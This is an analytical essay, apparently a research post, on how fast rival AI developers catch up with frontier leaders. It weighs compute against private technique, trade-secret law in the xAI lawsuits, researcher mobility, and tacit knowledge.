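One pair of models shows why the estimates vary so much. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch's index and came out eight and a half months later. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the compute, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 15-fold a year. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute, and Epoch calls its estimate of that figure speculative. The yearly rate would be about 6-fold if the true figure were half Epoch's estimate, and nearly 40-fold if it were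 double. A modest error in one input can therefore move the result across most of the range of estimates, and studies often fit their trends to only a handful of models.

The statistical methods also introduce errors. Some assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make one estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high. The estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the stage after the main training run where developers now teach models to reason.

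Much of the improvement that the rate measures seems to come from better data rather than better algorithms. Some comes from methods that save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Even after copying such a method perfectly, a follower with little compute would gain less from it.

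Followers have advantages that leaders lack, including knowing that the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. Followers can also distil a stronger model, which the leader can't do until it has built one. So rapid gains in catch-up efficiency don't mean that the frontier is advancing equally fast.

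Copying still takes time. Epoch estimates, for illustration, that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves. If three months is about right, a follower that matches a new model in four months had little time to study it first and had probably started work on something similar before the leader's release.

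### What release dates leave out

All of these lags compare release dates, so they miss any internal deployment before release. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a rival finishes an equally good one in May and releases it in June. The measured lag is two months, but the leader had the capability four months before the rival. If the leader had waited until June, the measured lag would have been zero. This omission matters more as companies use internal models for more of their research.

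Claude Mythos Preview, a recent example, never counted as holding first place in Epoch AI's record of leaders because the record lists an early version without a score. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that selected partners were using it before its public release.

Benchmarks may also make followers look closer than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that DeepSeek-R1, released four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, didn't fully match it on WeirdML, a separate set of machine-learning tasks. It also found that open-weight models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. A short lag in the average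 score can therefore hide a longer lag on work that followers didn't prepare for.

Most of the data also come from models developed before AI did much of the research. Epoch's four-month figure covers a period that ended on 28 May 2026, when the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads was still rising. The frontier in Epoch's data rose in a roughly straight line. In April, Epoch described the benefit of AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. If the companies with the most compute can run more of the best research agents, they could pull away even without gaining any further advantage in chips, but the lags measured so far give little evidence about whether this will happen.

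### Other industries

For comparison, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) to find out how soon rivals learned about a firm's new products and processes. Rivals typically knew of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the new product or process worked within about a year of its development. Processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products. Information spread through channels including staff who changed jobs, informal contacts between engineers, suppliers, and customers.

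AI followers seem fast compared with that baseline, especially since Mansfield measured only how long rivals took to get the information, while the AI lags also include the time to build a competing product. But some followers may have made the same discoveries independently, so the lags don't prove that AI secrets leak faster than industrial ones did.

AI development is also much faster. Mansfield noted that a major innovation often took three years or more to reach the market, so a rival would often hear of the project before it was half finished. A new model takes first place on Epoch's index about every seven weeks, so a follower seven months behind is about four record-holders behind.

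## How much of a lead comes from private technique, and how much from compute?

A company seven months behind the leader may lack the leader's methods or chips, or some of both. Only the methods can leak, so the more a lead depends on chips, the more of it would survive if every secret got out.

### An analysis of 809 models

Three MIT researchers have made the most direct attempt to separate the two. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they found its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and estimated its training compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They then fitted this equation:

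ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at a score of 50% and 1 at 73%. The period term captures efficiency gains that all developers share. The company term captures what one developer's models have in common, the "secret sauce". The remainder is what is specific to a single model.

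Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so an effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/0.79). The period effect, which is the gain shared across companies, is 0.69 for the last third of the data, so matching a late-2024 model with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times the compute. The company effects range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Nvidia and Microsoft. These figures compare each company with a group of small developers, not with another leading company. Models also varied within companies. After allowing for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th.

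Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance to the company that developed the model. Compute accounts for 32% across all 809 models, and nearly half of the variation is left over. Among the major developers' models, compute's share rises to 45%, and in some subsets the company's share reaches 34%.

In their best-known result, they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They applied the equation to the best models from the first and last periods of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between the two models, the score rose from 30% to 85% and training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold.

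The middle column below gives their breakdown of that rise. They also fitted the equation to the larger half of the major developers' models, and in that fit ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. The last column gives the breakdown for the same two models using the published coefficients from that second fit.

| Contribution to the rise in log-odds | All 809 models | Large models of major developers |
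|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

(The middle column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Compute is the largest contribution under both sets of coefficients, but its share of the rise falls from more than 100% with the first set to about two thirds with the second, and the company's contribution more than doubles. The second set is estimated from only 61 models, so it isn't clearly better, but the headline percentage evidently depends on which models go into the regression.

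### A lead at one moment is a different question

The starting point is a bigger problem, because Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period in the MIT data, but GPT-4 was the actual leader in mid-2023. Starting from a weaker model exaggerates how fast compute grew at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year, or roughly tenfold between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. In the MIT equation, a tenfold rise adds 0.79 to the log-odds, about as much as shared progress does.

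Even a correct figure for progress over time wouldn't measure the gap between two companies at the same moment. Rivals' compute budgets differ by much less than 5,000-fold. Epoch AI roughly estimated that DeepSeek used a seventh of GPT-5's compute for a model with a similar score. The MIT company effects imply that OpenAI was four to five times as compute-efficient as DeepSeek. On those numbers, technique and compute would matter about equally.

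I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison, because OpenAI's company effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69. A 95% interval for its advantage over small developers would run from one-fifth to about 500 times. The leading closed developers release few models and rarely publish their compute, so the study is least informative about the companies whose secrets matter most. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on one website's compute estimates for the large closed models. When they excluded those models, compute still contributed about twice as much to frontier progress as shared methods did.

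### Private technique the regression could miss

The data end before developers put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Two months later, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) still forecast that reinforcement learning would catch up with the available compute. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. According to an Epoch AI survey, early reasoning models were equivalent to roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some mathematics and science tests. That gain alone may have exceeded all the shared progress in the MIT sample.

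The company effect is also fixed for the whole period, so it can't show an advantage that grows. Suppose a company's advantage compounds, so that its methods start out no better than anyone else's and end up nine times as efficient. If its models are spread evenly over the period, the fixed effect is about threefold. Its early models are then less efficient than that effect predicts and its late ones more efficient, and both differences go into the remainder. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes changes in company effects, and they had too few models per company to test for them. The 14–18% is therefore weak evidence about whether a private advantage has begun to compound.

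Other parts of the company effect may not be private technique. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as company technique, although a teacher may belong to someone else. Epoch AI explains that distillation makes a student look so efficient because the usual accounting includes the student's training compute but leaves out the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. Epoch mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of the gains from synthetic data, which is a reason to be suspicious of Microsoft's sixtyfold advantage. What looks like private technique is partly a leak if the teacher is a rival's model, and if the teacher is the company's own, some of the advantage is compute the company used earlier.

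Training data could also inflate the effect. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. A company that trains on material resembling MMLU-Pro will look efficient on MMLU-Pro. Choosing good data is a skill, so some of this advantage is real technique, but it may be smaller on other work.

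Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, separately tested improvements in model design, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and in datasets, from a 9-billion-token collection of web pages to a much larger modern one with learned filters. On what they call a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. To the extent that this is right, a competitor that wants the leader's "algorithms" mostly needs the leader's data and the methods for producing it.

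### Why the same insight is worth less with fewer chips

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in which the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Thompson is an author of this paper too, so it isn't fully independent of the MIT regression.

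Researchers took a small Transformer and reversed well-known improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, cut it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Including published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test brought the total gain to less than a hundredfold.

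Scale may account for much of what was missing. Most of the small changes seem to cut the compute needed to match an older method by the same factor at every scale. For the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the factor grows with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it had reached 352 at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling) cut compute by another factor of 3.7. On a log scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct.

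Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year if compute keeps growing at its historical rate of about 4.1-fold a year. This means the advantage grows 2.2-fold for every tenfold rise in compute. So if the leader gains 352-fold by switching from LSTMs to the Transformer, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute gains about 160-fold.

A rival with less compute gains less from copying the Transformer than the leader does, but this loss is small next to the value of having the method at all. If the rival were still using LSTMs, the leader would have 3,520 times its effective compute, measured in LSTM terms. After the rival copied the Transformer, the ratio would fall to 22. A factor of 10 would come from the leader's additional chips, which no leak removes, and the remaining factor of 2.2 from the extra benefit the leader gets from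 scale. Scale-dependence hurts a university group with a few dozen chips much more than a large company with a somewhat smaller budget than the leader's.

All this depends on extrapolating the results of the scaling experiments, whose Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, across about five orders of magnitude of compute. According to Epoch AI's post, scale-dependence is plausible but the evidence for it is shaky. The post notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependence would.

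### Chips for finding out what works

Compute also affects who can discover a method or check whether a leaked one is worth using. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't much of a constraint, so its value became clear only later. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI.

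Josephson's team tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, while he estimates that the largest scale-dependent advances gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can do fewer near-frontier runs than before. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top-end chips. This seems right, but it also means that a rival needs enough chips for mid-sized experiments rather than a cluster as big as the leader's. For example, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, against 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and Josephson thinks DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale.

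Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A follower that learns from a leak which experiments to skip can therefore save a lot of compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, compute and staff are good substitutes, and plentiful research labour can keep progress going with a fixed stock of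 chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits progress.

Whitfill and Wu's first model, which counts raw compute, gave 2.58. Their second counts the near-frontier experiments a company has enough compute to run, since experiments need more compute as models grow. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The evidence doesn't settle which model is right, partly because there were only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute on research as on training, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate closer to nine times as much for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second model, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never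 changes in the data.

Automated researchers don't remove the compute constraint, because they run on chips too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats a company's fixed stock of compute as the limit on its automated workforce, but leaves out the experiments and training runs that would compete for the same chips. Agents already compete with other research for chips at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be modest. Even so, a rival running the same agents would have fewer chips left for testing the agents' ideas.

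### Are secrets worth more than a cluster 100 times larger?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took nearly the opposite view in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He predicted that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He compared this with American export controls on chips, which he thought raised Chinese companies' compute costs perhaps threefold.

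Aschenbrenner starts from a trend in which efficiency grows about threefold a year, with further gains from improvements after the main training run. At threefold a year, a tenfold advantage requires a lead in methods of about two years, and a hundredfold advantage about four. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also thought developers would run out of useful text to train on, so more compute alone would stop helping and they would need a new approach, perhaps based on reinforcement learning or synthetic data. He argued that the past was a poor guide because developers used to publish their methods and had now stopped.

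The lags measured so far are much shorter than he had in mind. A lag of three to seven months amounts to a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 in efficiency if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 1.8 to 3.8 if it grows tenfold. This doesn't refute him, because he was estimating what secrets would be worth if companies kept them, and he expected them to leak. Reasoning models partly fit his argument. They were a new approach worth roughly a tenfold gain, at the low end of his range, but several rivals had their own versions within months.

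The history of the Transformer also supports him more than the MIT headline suggests. On the extrapolated figures, a rival without it would have needed far more than 100 times the compute to keep up. Most other improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and a rival missing one of those could make up for it by buying more chips. So the disagreement is largely about whether companies will find more methods as valuable as the Transformer and keep them private.

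Automated research may not soon produce many techniques that each help as much as a much larger cluster would. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. Some of the easier gains are also limited. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If most gains are of this kind, a leader could find many useful secrets without any single one having as large an effect as a much larger cluster.

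Better data could decide between these views. One test would be to repeat the MIT regression with reasoning models and a separate company effect for each year. If private technique is compounding, the leader's effect should grow faster than its rivals'. Another would be to compare companies with similar compute budgets, which should have similar models if compute explains most of the lead, whatever they keep secret. Both tests need reliable figures for training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues say are scarce for models since 2024.

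Companies could also test their own recent methods at several scales and publish the size of the gains without describing the methods. If the gains rise steeply with scale, a rival with little compute would gain less from a leak. To find out whether more researchers can make up for having fewer chips, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a rival that acquired the leader's automated researchers would still need many more chips to benefit from them.

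## What do researchers carry with them when they change employer?

Anyone who worked on a company's private techniques can describe them from memory to a new employer. How much the new employer gains depends on how much that person knows and how much of it the law lets them use.

### What the law allows

Researchers who move to a competitor may keep using their general skills, such as running a large training job or noticing early that one is failing. A trade secret, by contrast, is information that is valuable because others lack it and that its owner takes care to protect. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk), advice from the law firm Fenwick, lists proprietary code, model architectures, training data and optimization methods as examples. Information that the field already knows or could easily find out doesn't qualify, even if a company calls it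 confidential.

Knowledge of what worked and what failed can be either ordinary experience or a trade secret. An engineer's knowledge that training on long tasks tends to be unstable is ordinary experience. The exact settings that fixed the instability at her last employer are more likely to be a secret. The law doesn't require her to forget them when she leaves. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company misappropriates a secret by improperly acquiring, disclosing or using it, not merely by possessing it.

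California, where many of the leading developers are based, also bans most non-compete agreements, the contracts that stop people from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California courts reject a related doctrine, inevitable disclosure. In many other jurisdictions, this doctrine lets a company argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. A California court rejected the argument in 2002 because accepting it would in effect turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete.

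Elsewhere in the United States, enforcement of non-competes varies by state and over time. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites research linking California's ban to higher mobility among IT workers and the growth of Silicon Valley. It also cites an estimate that executives who sign non-competes are about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year, which is a small effect.

A long notice period delays a move but doesn't forbid it. Suppose an engineer in London had to spend six months away from her work before she could join a rival. She would keep her skills, but her knowledge of her old employer's methods would be six months old. The median record on Epoch AI's index has recently lasted a little over three months before another company beat it, so some of what she knew might no longer be worth copying.

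### An engineer, his files and his memory

Two lawsuits by xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, show how courts have applied these rules. The first was against Xuechen Li, who joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, xAI alleged that he uploaded its data to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. He planned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI also said he had sold about $7 million of its shares and had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he took secrets and tried to hide it.

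Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary order within a week. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. Until then, he also couldn't discuss generative AI with a competitor's staff or customers. He had to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that investigators could search them.

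This order had much the same effect as a non-compete, but only until xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. After that, Li could have worked for a rival with everything he remembered, although he still couldn't lawfully disclose or use xAI's secrets.

OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. A criminal investigation was under way by September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). When xAI's lawyers asked Li whether he had shared its secrets with OpenAI, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The allegations against him were still unproven when Lin ruled on the second lawsuit in June 2026.

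### xAI's case against OpenAI

The second suit was against OpenAI itself. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI alleged that two of them, including Li, took source code and other confidential material. It said that several of the eight had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI files while they were negotiating.

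Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI. She accepted that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", according to heise online's *No plausible claim*. The order against Li had also weakened xAI's position, because he never started work at OpenAI and xAI therefore couldn't argue that he had used its secrets there.

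Lin allowed xAI to amend its complaint but refused to pause the case for six months while xAI looked for more evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave to OpenAI engineers while the company was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4.

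The alleged contents of Li's slides give a fair idea of what a researcher can carry to a new employer. They included xAI's training recipes and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training), which recipes had worked best, and what had gone wrong. xAI claimed that the slides disclosed several trade secrets. The court never decided whether they did, and xAI hadn't filed a copy of them.

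Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she gave three main reasons:

- Employers routinely ask candidates about past work. This doesn't imply that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal anything secret.
- xAI hadn't shown that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. Even the word "confidential" on the first slide could have referred to Li's promise to keep his talks with OpenAI private.
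- A company doesn't "acquire" a secret by passively hearing it. Acquisition requires active conduct.

OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a campaign of harassment by Musk, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, so the dismissal could still be reversed.

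Lin's decision suggests that a candidate could reveal a good deal of technical knowledge in an interview without making the new employer liable, as long as nobody there solicits a secret, recognizes one or later uses it. The decision isn't evidence that OpenAI learned nothing, because Lin ruled only on whether xAI's allegations, if true, would amount to a case.

Even a company with a stronger complaint would find it hard to prove that a competitor used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former chief executive allegedly copied its code and founded a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. An expert testified that nobody could have developed that capability independently so fast, and in 2019 a court granted a preliminary injunction based on this and other evidence.

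That argument would rarely work between leading AI developers. Rivals often match a new model within a few months anyway, and a competitor with its own research programme has an innocent explanation for doing so. An improvement in a model's scores also doesn't show which method produced it. Trade-secret law therefore probably does more to stop people from copying files, which leaves traces, than from using what they remember.

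### How many researchers move?

There seems to be no reliable public count of moves between the leading developers in 2025 and 2026. The eight departures in xAI's lawsuit are a minimum for one pair of companies in one summer. Every original co-founder of xAI except Musk had left by June 2026, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), but that doesn't show how many joined competitors. Neither figure is enough to estimate a rate for the industry.

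Wang and colleagues did count moves systematically, but for a wider group and an earlier period. They found 109,045 moves by AI workers between firms from 2010 to 2023. The hiring firms in their sample are all listed on the US stock market, so the count leaves out moves to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Even an advantage in chips can leak in part when someone changes employer. Uday Ruddarraju led the team that built Colossus, xAI's supercomputer of more than 250,000 chips. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 to run its computing infrastructure, and OpenAI promoted him a year later, according to Financial Express' *Meet Uday Ruddarraju*. He couldn't take the chips with him, but someone who has already brought a cluster of that size into service may be able to do it faster the second time, and can lawfully take that skill to a new employer.

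### Does hiring make the new employer more productive?

Economists have looked for the effect of such moves in company accounts. The best-known study, by Tambe and Hitt (2014), covered IT workers. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that firms that hired experienced IT staff from IT-intensive companies could gain the equivalent of 20–30% of what those companies earned on their own IT investments.

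Wang and colleagues adapted the same method for AI. They searched about 460 million job records for AI-related keywords and identified roughly 1.2 million AI workers. They then calculated an "AI pool" for each of 3,502 public firms. A firm's pool is the average share of staff working on AI at the companies it hired AI workers from, weighted by how many of those hires came from each. If a firm hired three AI workers from a company where 10% of staff work on AI, and one from a company where 2% do, its pool is 8%. The pool depends on where a firm's AI hires came from, but not on how many it made.

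Wang and colleagues compared each firm's sales with its AI pool, after allowing for materials, capital, and the firm's own AI and other staff. The estimated contribution was about 0.5%. Both quantities are in logarithms, so doubling the AI pool goes with about 0.35% more sales. Previous research on IT workers usually found a contribution of 2–3%, but IT workers were about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2%. They conclude that the AI effect is two to three times as large relative to the number of workers, though their rounded figures give a ratio of roughly 1.7 to 2.5.

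Better-run firms may hire from more AI-intensive companies, which would make the effect look larger than it is. To deal with this, the researchers used differences in non-compete enforcement between the states that the hires came from, since these affect who can move but shouldn't directly affect the new employer's sales. The effect remained positive, but they don't rely on its size in this test, so the evidence that some knowledge transfers is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

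They also found that workers from companies that had flat hierarchies and experimented rapidly brought larger gains. They attribute this to generalists, who have seen more of how a system works and can take more of that knowledge with them. But their measure of flatness may partly reflect the size of the previous employer, because it divides total staff by the number of management levels, which is capped at 12. A company with 60,000 people and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 people and three levels scores 20.

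These findings are weak evidence about what happens when one frontier developer hires from another. Most of the AI workers in the sample were probably applying known methods to products such as search or pricing, rather than inventing new ways to train models. A company that is already good at training large models may gain less from a typical hire, but it may gain much more from someone who knows something it doesn't.

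### How much do insiders know?

Anyone who works at a leading developer knows things that outsiders don't, but people disagree about how much they matter. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the Redwood Research blog, Buck and Anders estimate how many months into the future an outsider would have to see for that to be as useful as an insider's private information. Their median guess is 2.5 months, and the company staff they asked gave similar answers. They would still like someone to do a proper survey.

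They consider algorithms and architectures historically "the least important area of insider knowledge". They rank how companies train models to behave safely higher, followed by what unreleased models can do. They argue that companies can't have many secret techniques, because open-weight models aren't far behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data. But they concede in a footnote that open-weight developers have probably distilled other companies' models, so these developers' algorithms may be further behind than their models' scores suggest.

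Counihan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and treat departing staff as a serious risk, because a competitor with a company's trade secrets could gain an advantage that might otherwise take years and billions of dollars to replicate. They are lawyers who advise companies on this risk, so they have some reason to stress it. But they are mainly concerned with code, data and other material that an employee has no right to take, while the Redwood estimate covers what the employee knows. An employee who obeys the law might bring a modest amount of information, much less than one who copies the code repository could.

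The Redwood estimate also measures how useful the information is for making AI safer, and a rival would value that information differently. For example, Buck and Anders write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about Chinchilla scaling before Google DeepMind published it, and that it would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. For a rival, its 3.7-fold saving in compute would have been worth about eleven months of progress, if efficiency improves fourfold per year. Anyone involved could have explained the central idea, training a smaller model on more data, in a minute.

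Another of their examples suggests that staff don't carry every important idea to rivals straight away. OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train models to reason this way. If that is true, the method hadn't spread as fast as OpenAI expected. But knowledge can evidently leave a company without anyone resigning, since Buck and Anders sometimes hear about one company's work from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell them things that sound like important secrets.

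Meta offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million in 2025, according to press reports cited by Wang and colleagues. These offers are weak evidence of the value of the secrets researchers carry, because Meta would also be paying for their future work and keeping it from competitors. Hiring well-known people also doesn't guarantee results, and Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October.

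The 2.5-month figure is at least plausible for what an ordinary technical employee knows about current work, and a six-month notice period would outlast it. But the figure leaves out skill, which lasts longer, and an average can hide a rare secret like Chinchilla scaling. Most hires probably save the new employer some failed experiments. That can save a lot of compute, but it gives the new employer much less than the old employer's whole lead.

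### When agents do more of the research

There are no data yet on how automation changes what departing researchers take with them, so the effects have to be inferred from how the work is organized. If agents run most of the experiments, fewer people may understand each gain. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter.

Suppose a rival needs five pieces of knowledge to rebuild a method, a different group of people knows each piece, and each person has a 10% chance of joining the rival within a year. If 20 people know each piece, the rival has an 88% chance of getting any given piece and about a 52% chance of getting all five. If only three people know each piece, those chances fall to 27% and about 0.15%.

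The calculation assumes that people decide to leave independently, but they often don't. A whole team that moved together could bring all five pieces at once, and the eight people who left xAI left at around the same time. And a rival that already has four of the pieces needs only one more.

A company could deliberately reduce the number of people who know each piece by splitting up teams and restricting access. Counihan and colleagues recommend giving employees only the code and data that their role requires, and Buck and Anders report that AI companies already separate some of their work. They expect a leader to become more secretive if its own AI puts it well ahead, and gossip might then stop. Splitting up teams has a drawback, though. If generalists take more knowledge to a new employer because they understand how the parts fit together, they are probably also more useful to their current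 one.

Automation could make some departures more damaging. A researcher who supervises agents on twenty projects may remember less about each one than a specialist would, but she may know which three ideas worked. Her new employer's agents could then do much of the rebuilding, so a short list of successful ideas would be more valuable than it was when people had to write all the code.

Agents might also make it easier to prove that a company used a secret. If an engineer typed her former employer's settings into an agent's instructions, the new employer's logs could contain the evidence. A court could order the company to produce those logs, but only if the case reached that stage, which xAI's didn't.

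## How much of frontier AI engineering cannot be copied from a description?

Even a complete description of a training method may not be enough for others to use it, because some of what its inventors know is skill. Most cyclists couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner ride at the first attempt. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term *tacit knowledge* for such knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

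If a skill can't be written down, a rival has to hire someone who has it or learn it through practice. A skill that merely hasn't been written down could be documented tomorrow and then leak like any other file. Trade secrets are different, because a company may already have written them down in full and kept them private. The proportions of code, mathematics and web pages in a training run are this kind of secret, because they are a list of numbers. Knowing how to choose better proportions for the next run is closer to a skill.

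### A laser and a bomb

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas, so the laboratory used pulses too short for an arc to form. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied other laboratories that were trying to build the laser and interviewed scientists at each one. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

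Collins found that nobody built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and nobody succeeded if their informant was a middleman who hadn't built one. The Canadian inventors had managed without anyone to teach them, though, so personal contact seems to have saved the other laboratories a period of trial and error. It isn't clear how long that would have been.

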